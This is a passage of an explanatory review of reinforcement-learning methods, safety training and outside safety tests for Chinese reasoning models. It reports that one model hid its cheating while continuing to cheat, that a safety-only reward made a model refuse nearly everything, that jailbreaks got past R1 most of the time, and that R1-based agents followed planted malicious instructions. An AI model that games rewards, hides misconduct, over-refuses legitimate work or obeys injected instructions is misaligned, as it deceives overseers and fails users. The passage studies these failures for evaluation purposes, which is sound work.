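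The first term makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The second pulls each answer's probability back toward its value under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model at the start of the iteration, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull. The pull increases gradually as the probability moves away from that value, so no token suddenly stops contributing to the update.

Like GRPO, this rule doesn't use a value model, the extra scoring network in PPO. Kimi Team and colleagues argue that a value model could even do harm. If the model being trained could continue with either a correct step or a mistaken one, a perfect value model would rate the mistaken step lower, and training would discourage it. But the model needs practice at finding and correcting its mistakes to solve hard problems. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a response that includes a mistake and its correction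 still earns a reward if it ends with the right answer.

They offer this as a hypothesis, without an experiment. A weakness is that rewarding only the final answer also discourages mistaken steps on average, because those steps lead to fewer right answers. A value model changes the average update only when training uses its estimates in place of the actual result.

ByteDance's results also count against the argument that value models prevent long reasoning. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, which has no value model, and separately with VAPO, which has one. The model scored 50 on AIME 2024 with DAPO and 60.4 with VAPO.

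### Controlling the length of answers

RL tends to lengthen chains of thought, which raises accuracy but also the cost of training and using the model. Moonshot therefore gave k1.5 a length reward. If the shortest and longest answers to a question have $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ tokens, a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earns

$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

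Correct answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens earn +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer earns $\lambda$ or 0, whichever is lower, so it gets no bonus for being short. Moonshot multiplied the length reward by a weight and added it to the usual reward of 1 or 0. If the weight is below 2, the longest correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one.

One drawback of the length reward is that it depends only on relative length. If there are only two answers, both correct, with 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they receive +0.5 and −0.5 despite the trivial difference. The reward also slowed learning early on, so Moonshot began training without it.

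Very long answers can also delay the rest of the system. Moonshot limited how much of an answer the model could write in one iteration, saved any unfinished answer and continued it in the next. Its methods for making a short-answer version of k1.5 included fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight, averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model, and further RL with a tighter length limit. The short version scored 60.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 77.5 for the long one.

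MiniMax wanted longer answers from M1, so during training it raised the limit on answer length from 40,000 tokens to 48,000, 56,000, 64,000, 72,000 and then 80,000. Before each increase, the team checked that the model's predictions had stabilised and that its longest answers were approaching the limit.

Late in each stage, the ends of answers turned into garbled text. Wrong answers had grown faster than right ones and reached the length limit first. CISPO weights all tokens in a group equally. If a right answer has 20,000 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one has 40,000 tokens and an advantage of −1, the wrong answer gets twice the total weight, and every update beyond token 20,000 is negative. This probably caused the garbling, because negative updates make the model's chosen tokens less likely without indicating better ones.

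MiniMax rebalanced the weighting between long and short answers, lowered CISPO's upper cap and tightened the limit on the size of each update. It also stopped an answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself. The 80,000-token version scored 86.0 on AIME 2024, against 83.3 for the 40,000-token version, but only 63.5 against 67.8 on a test of handling retail customers' requests with tools. Length may explain only part of the maths gain, since the 80,000-token version also had more training on harder problems.

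Zhipu had the opposite experience with stepwise lengthening. *GLM-4.5* reports that, in a test on a smaller model, RL with a 64,000-token limit from the start worked better than raising the limit in stages. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to write answers that long, and the stages with lower limits made it lose that ability, which it never fully recovered. MiniMax doesn't report a comparison with starting at 80,000 tokens, so the two results may not conflict. Stepwise lengthening makes more sense for a model that hasn't yet learned to write at the full length.

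### Numerical errors and the cost of a run

Labs usually generate answers with one program and calculate updates with another. Given the same weights, both programs should assign each token the same probability. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training program gives it 0.012, the ratio of the second to the first is 1.2 before any update to the weights. In M1's training, the two sets of probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and the reward stopped rising.

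MiniMax checked the model layer by layer and found very large values in the output layer, where rounding errors mattered most. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to rise again. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the same change raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once their other improvements were in place, but it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

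MiniMax also had to adjust the optimizer. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a small constant, often $10^{-8}$. Most of M1's gradients were smaller than $10^{-14}$, so that constant would have dominated the sum and made the updates tiny. MiniMax reduced it to $10^{-15}$.

Zhipu ran into another mismatch when it trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters. For each new token, GLM-5's attention selects 2,048 earlier positions to read. According to *GLM-5* (2026), fast selection programs that could give different results on identical inputs ruined RL within a few steps. Zhipu switched to a slightly slower program that always makes the same selection for the same input.

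M1's full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost $534,700 in rental. That is roughly 258,000 GPU hours, about six times the 41,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1. This excludes MiniMax's earlier training of the base model on an extra 7.5 trillion tokens of text. M1's design kept the cost down because seven of every eight layers use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of its length. MiniMax estimates that M1 needs about a quarter of the computation R1 would need to generate 100,000 tokens.

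### Qwen3's four stages

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model in four stages: a cold start, RL on reasoning, a stage that combined thinking with direct answering, and RL on general tasks. For the cold start, the team removed solutions that looked like guesswork and questions that an older model could answer without reasoning. It kept this stage short to avoid limiting how much RL could improve the model.

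Reasoning RL with GRPO on the 3,995 selected problems then raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, but it started from a score of 15.6, and labs use different amounts of data per step. The Qwen3 team used large batches, many answers per problem and several updates per batch, and kept the model's answers varied enough for it to continue exploring.

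Next, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers with and without a chain of thought. A flag in the user's message selects the mode. The combined model also learned to answer from unfinished reasoning, though the team hadn't trained this ability directly. Users can therefore limit the length of the reasoning by setting a thinking budget. When the model reaches the limit, the system stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer with what it has. Accuracy rises smoothly as the budget increases.

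The last two stages made the model more useful overall but slightly worse at hard maths and programming. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores for the 32-billion-parameter version in thinking mode:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After combining modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
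| ToolUse (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The team suggests that training on a broad range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the loss.

Alibaba trained most of its smaller models by distillation instead of repeating all four stages. It first fine-tuned each small model on a large model's answers. The small model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probability for each token towards the large model's. The team compared this second step with RL, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model and using only maths and programming problems.

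| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, at least one right answer in 64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 90.0 | Not given |
| With RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| With distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result than RL with a tenth of the GPU hours. A likely reason is that RL gives one score for a whole answer, while in distillation the large model provides feedback on every token. The comparison somewhat favours distillation because it leaves out the GPU hours needed to train the large model.

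The results also fit Yue and colleagues' finding that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve. RL left the 64-try score on AIME 2024 at 90.0, while distillation raised it to 93.3. But the test has 30 problems, so that rise is one extra problem. AIME 2025 showed the same pattern, again with a difference of one problem.

### Training models to use tools

An agent might search the web, read a page, run a program and then decide what to do next. *Kimi K2* explains that examples of such work are rare in ordinary text and expensive to collect, so Moonshot generated them. Its system created tools, agents and tasks, then recorded the agents completing the tasks in simulated and real environments. Moonshot then trained K2 with RL on a mix of tasks with checkable results and tasks where K2 judged its own responses.

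Zhipu used a similar process to prepare fine-tuning data for GLM-4.5. It collected real tools, had language models simulate others, and generated tasks that required these tools. An existing model attempted each task, with another model playing the user when the task involved a conversation. Several judge models then checked the attempts, and Zhipu kept only the successful ones.

Zhipu trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, so that training one skill would not weaken another. It then fine-tuned the base model on millions of answers from these experts, some with long reasoning and some without. Like Qwen3, the resulting model can either write out long reasoning first or answer directly.

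In RL for agents, GLM-4.5 was rewarded only for the final outcome. For web searches, this meant a correct answer, and for software tasks, it mostly meant passing tests. If the model wrote a tool call in the wrong format, the attempt ended with a reward of zero. The model was trained only on the text it wrote, not on the tools' replies. Rewarding only the final outcome gives little guidance on long tasks, because a good search followed by a bad last step earns the same as a bad search.

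Agent RL is also slow, so Zhipu alternated it with distillation. When progress levelled off, the team replaced the original cold-start examples with answers from the RL-trained model, fine-tuned a new model on them and resumed RL on harder tasks.

For GLM-5, Zhipu ran generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs so that short tasks wouldn't have to wait for long ones. The drawback is that the model may change several times during a single task. Zhipu compared each token's current probability with the one recorded when the model wrote it, and ignored tokens for which the ratio of the two fell outside a set range. It also discarded attempts that began under too old a version of the model and attempts that failed because the test environment crashed.

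CISPO would keep such tokens at a reduced weight, while GLM-5's agent training ignores them. If the probability of "Wait" rose from 0.01 to 0.03, a ratio of 3, GLM-5's agent training would drop the token under any limit below 3. Dropping it makes some sense in this stage, since a large ratio may only mean that the data is out of date. GLM-5 had also already learned to reason in an earlier RL stage, which used fresh answers for every update, so ratios stayed close to 1 and clipping rarely mattered. *GLM-5* credits the new method with more stable training but doesn't compare it directly with CISPO.

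GLM-5 went through RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general use in turn, an order that risks the kind of loss Alibaba saw. Zhipu therefore added a final round of distillation, with saved models from earlier stages as teachers. The advantage of each token is

$$A_{i,t}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the current model gives it 0.2, the advantage is about 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. No reward is necessary, and one answer per question is enough because there is no group average to calculate.

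The supply of tasks had also grown. MiniMax used several thousand software problems for M1 in 2025. For GLM-5, Zhipu built more than 10,000 software environments covering nine programming languages, and added thousands of tasks in a computer terminal. One agent wrote each terminal task and its tests, and another revised them, partly to remove shortcuts that a model could exploit.

Outsiders can't easily check how much of the progress comes from these tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains small agents on synthetic tasks, notes that reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2 all describe synthetic data as central to agent RL. None of those labs released the data or described in detail how they made it.

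## Training for safety and testing the result

Training on competition maths and software repair does not teach a model to refuse requests for help with a crime. DeepSeek added safety training in R1's final RL stage, and its report describes the training and the model's subsequent safety performance in more detail than the others in the group.

### R1's safety and language rewards

DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines, and trained a reward model to distinguish the two. This model scores one response at a time, whereas the helpfulness reward model was trained on pairs of responses. The final RL stage then included 12,000 questions about harmlessness and 66,000 about helpfulness. The safety training was short because these general questions were added only in the last 400 steps.

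The helpfulness reward model scores only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with how R1 reasons. The safety reward model scores the reasoning as well. Users can see R1's reasoning, so a refusal at the end does little good if harmful instructions have already appeared there.

Scoring a model's reasoning is risky because the model may change what it writes there without changing how it behaves. One OpenAI model, for example, stopped mentioning its cheating but kept cheating. R1 could likewise have learned to leave harmful thoughts out of its reasoning without becoming safer. But its reasoning still contained so much unsafe material after training that the training probably put little pressure on it to do so.

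Each training question belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and the answer earns only the matching reward. A flat refusal can therefore score as well as a careful answer on a safety question. In the January preprint, DeepSeek said safety RL had made R1 refuse some questions on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7% on the test, and DeepSeek estimated that it would have scored above 70% without safety RL.

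DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. The reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, so for an English question, 900 English words out of 1,000 earn 0.9. DeepSeek tested this on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, not on R1. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as RL went on. Maths scores barely changed and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people prefer readable reasoning, which is also easier to check for harmful content.

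### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek's own chat service has another layer of protection outside the model. After each turn, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with 11 safety standards and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the response. Screening by keyword saves computation, but a harmful request that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3.

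Many of the standards would be familiar anywhere, such as those against hate speech, invented medical guidance and advice on making weapons. Others reflect Chinese rules. Responses must comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and must not explain how to get around network restrictions or predict events likely to cause public alarm, such as a stock market crash.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives results with and without this filter. The first two rows below show safety scores (higher is better), and the last two show the percentage of unsafe responses (lower is better). Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

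| Test | R1 with filter | R1 alone | V3 alone | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score on six public benchmarks | 95.0 | 85.9 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| Safety score on HarmBench (harmful requests) | 89.3 | 35.0 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 83.3 |
| Unsafe responses, DeepSeek's own questions | 8.5 | 25.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 10.7 |
| Unsafe responses, same questions with jailbreaks | 4.3 | 85.9 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 26.2 |

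The average of 85.9 may overstate the unfiltered model's safety. DeepSeek gives a separate unfiltered score only for HarmBench and uses the same scores for the other five benchmarks in both averages. The 54-point drop on HarmBench, divided by six, accounts for the whole 9-point difference between the averages.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright requests, because R1 will write out song lyrics when asked. These requests can explain only part of the low score, since they make up a quarter of HarmBench's standard text prompts. Failing all of them would lower the score by 25 points, and R1 lost 65. R1's visible reasoning also lowered the score. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and judged only the answer, the unfiltered score rose from 35.0 to 58.0.

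Anyone can download R1's weights and run them without DeepSeek's filter, so the scores for R1 alone are the relevant ones for those users. DeepSeek advises developers to add a similar filter. The scores for R1 alone aren't directly comparable with those of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude, because the closed models' scores include whatever filters their makers use, and outsiders can't switch those off.

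V3 is a fairer comparison because it shares R1's base model and DeepSeek also tested it without a filter. Jailbreaks roughly doubled V3's rate of unsafe responses, from 17.6% to 36.4%, but raised R1's from 25.2% to 85.9%. A missing filter therefore can't explain R1's weakness. Reasoning training might explain it, but the two models also had different safety training.

DeepSeek describes R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That description is reasonable for direct questions and fits a test in 50 languages, where R1 alone scored 74.2% and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. It is not true of jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe responses nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

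The filter works largely by refusing. On DeepSeek's own questions, it raised R1's refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%, and the rate reached 87.3% under jailbreaks. DeepSeek counted automatic refusals as safe on the public benchmarks. In the 50-language test, a refusal earned four points out of five, so a system that refused everything would have scored 80%, well above what R1 scored without the filter.

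DeepSeek itself wrote the 1,120 questions, which cover 28 kinds of risk in Chinese and English, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. In a sample, GPT-4o's judgments matched human judgments more than 95% of the time. The large gaps in the table are probably real, but differences of two or three points mean little.

### What the other reports disclose

The other labs published much less. The table covers the main text of each technical report.

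| Model | Safety data | Safety reward in RL | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 106,000 labelled prompts and responses, 12,000 RL questions | Separate reward model | Public benchmarks, own questions, 50 languages, jailbreaks |
| Kimi k1.5 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | Part of the SFT data | None reported | None reported |
| Qwen3 | Safety labels on pre-training text | None reported | None reported |
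| MiMo | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| MiniMax-M1 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Kimi K2 | Human-written risky prompts, expanded automatically | Pass or fail from a judge model | Red-teaming against three other models |
| GLM-4.5 | Human preference labels that take safety into account | Part of a general reward model | SafetyBench |

ByteDance included safety examples among 100,000 SFT samples without checkable answers. *Seed1.5-Thinking* says fine-tuning made the model less harmful than one trained by RL directly from the base model, but gives no measurements. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text for safety and other qualities to help it filter and mix the data. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists five aims for general RL: following instructions, following formats, matching human preferences, using tools and handling specialised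 tasks. Safety is not among them, though a preference reward may discourage some harmful answers.

Moonshot disclosed far more about its safety work on K2 than it had for k1.5 six months earlier. It trained K2 on prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, using one model to write harder versions of the prompts and another to judge K2's responses. It then red-teamed K2, DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Qwen3, meaning it tried to make them misbehave. The models' ranking varied with the type of attack. Moonshot used only a few prompts for each combination of risk and attack, so small differences between the models are unreliable.

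Zhipu reports that GLM-4.5 scored 89.9 on SafetyBench, against 90.5 for Kimi K2 and 89.7 for GPT-4.1. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can recognise the safe option. That isn't enough to establish that a model is safe, since R1 did reasonably well on most public safety benchmarks and most jailbreaks still worked on it. Zhipu's 2026 report on GLM-5 gives no more detail about safety. It lists three aims for general RL (correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks) and doesn't list safety separately.

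A lab may still do safety work that its main report leaves out. Five months after the Qwen3 report, Alibaba published the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes a family of classifiers that label prompts and responses as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team trained them on 1.19 million examples, including reasoning from Qwen3 and R1.

The team also used a classifier as the reward for safety RL on Qwen3-4B. The simplest version gave 1 if both the reasoning and the answer were safe, and 0 otherwise. A second version added a score $h$ from a helpfulness reward model:

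$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $h$ is 2, a safe and useful answer earns 2, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10, so training favors refusing over causing harm, and a safe, useful answer over both. The team tested the results in thinking mode on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. Because a model could have learned just to get good ratings from Qwen3Guard, they used two other judges: the outside classifier WildGuard and a larger Qwen3 model.

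| Qwen3-4B | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by larger Qwen3 | Refusals | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety RL | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Safety reward only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 66.3 | 53.1 |
| Safety and helpfulness | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 63.5 | 51.2 |

With the safety reward alone, the model refused nearly everything, a shortcut that R1's reward design also left open. The combined reward avoided this and still made the model much safer, but it lowered its scores by about 2 points on AIME and 5 on GPQA. The size of the safety gain depends on which model judges the responses. The larger Qwen3 model still classified about one response in six as unsafe, while WildGuard classified about one in forty as unsafe.

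As the first row shows, the Qwen3-4B that Alibaba released in the spring gave unsafe responses to roughly half of these mostly harmful prompts. Readers could not have learned of this weakness from the original report.

### Outside tests of harmful requests

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with jailbreaks on 50 random HarmBench prompts, and every attack succeeded. With only 50 prompts, the true success rate could still be about 94%. The same attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% against GPT-4o, but only 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 was therefore unusually vulnerable for a reasoning model at the time, but not much more so than some well-known models without long reasoning.

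The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a larger evaluation in September 2025. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It considered R1-0528, an updated R1, to be DeepSeek's most secure model. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

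The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance and warned against relying on foreign AI. Critics objected to this framing, including the developer Eric Hartford, who accused CAISI of presenting ordinary weaknesses of open models as a security threat. The criticism has some merit, because running the weights directly leaves out DeepSeek's filter, while closed US models may come with filters. But CAISI's reference group also included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% is consistent with CAISI's results. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had acknowledged in *Nature* that open models without a filter face more serious jailbreak problems.

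These tests show that R1 was easy to misuse, but they don't show that learning to reason was the cause. Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that distilled R1 models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. They also found more harmful content in R1's reasoning than in its answers. In *SafeChain* (2025), Fengqing Jiang and colleagues found that making reasoning models skip their reasoning improved safety without further training.

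The distilled models' behaviour has a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless, and DeepSeek gave these models no RL afterwards, so they never had R1's safety stage. Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach (2025) provide better evidence that reasoning itself contributes. They found that models trained to reason on harmless maths or code sometimes identified a request as harmful and then justified answering it, for instance by assuming that the user meant well. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely fixed this.

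Reasoning training can probably weaken refusals, but it doesn't have to, and restoring them afterwards may make a model worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that safety training restored refusals in reasoning models but lowered their reasoning accuracy. Alibaba's experiment suggests that the loss can be small.

### Chinese rules and political censorship

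China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content such as material that incites subversion or harms national unity. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt development that doesn't involve a public service in China, so they apply more directly to DeepSeek's app than to a copy of R1 running abroad.

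Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 types of risk for the assessment. A provider should keep at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 keywords. On a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the responses must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a provider can't block the whole subject. A separate rule began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, and a national standard with requirements similar to those in the 2024 guidance took effect that November.

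The labs behind public chatbots in China therefore had to test for safety, regardless of what they published. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its safety index, but noted that voluntary disclosure is less customary in China, where regulation already covers some of the same issues. The Chinese assessments are a poor substitute for published results, though, since outsiders don't see the scores and much of the testing concerns politics.

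Political censorship also affects the models' weights, as well as the apps. In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo tested R1 on 1,360 prompts about topics sensitive in China, and it refused about 85%. Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke refusals, so the rate is weak evidence of how R1 behaves in ordinary use. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) used a more balanced design, putting 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's model refused 36%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate.

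CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In a separate evaluation, it found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as US models did. CAISI is a US agency, and this measure depends on its judgement of what is misleading.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, which describes Alibaba's classifier, defines politically sensitive content as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On Alibaba's own Chinese test prompts for this category, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 out of 100, while six of seven classifiers from other developers scored below 20. Those six may be bad at spotting political falsehoods in Chinese, or they may apply a different standard from Alibaba's for what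 counts as one.

Political censorship may also affect the code a model writes. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that R1's weights produced insecure code for 19% of ordinary requests, but for 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had caused this by accident. The company sells security products and tested mainly one Chinese model, so the result needs independent replication.

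Developers can remove much of the censorship by retraining the weights. The US search company Perplexity did so in February 2025 and reported that its version of R1 answered questions on the censored topics and reasoned roughly as well as the original. Retraining can also remove safety tuning, a risk DeepSeek acknowledges in its safety statement.
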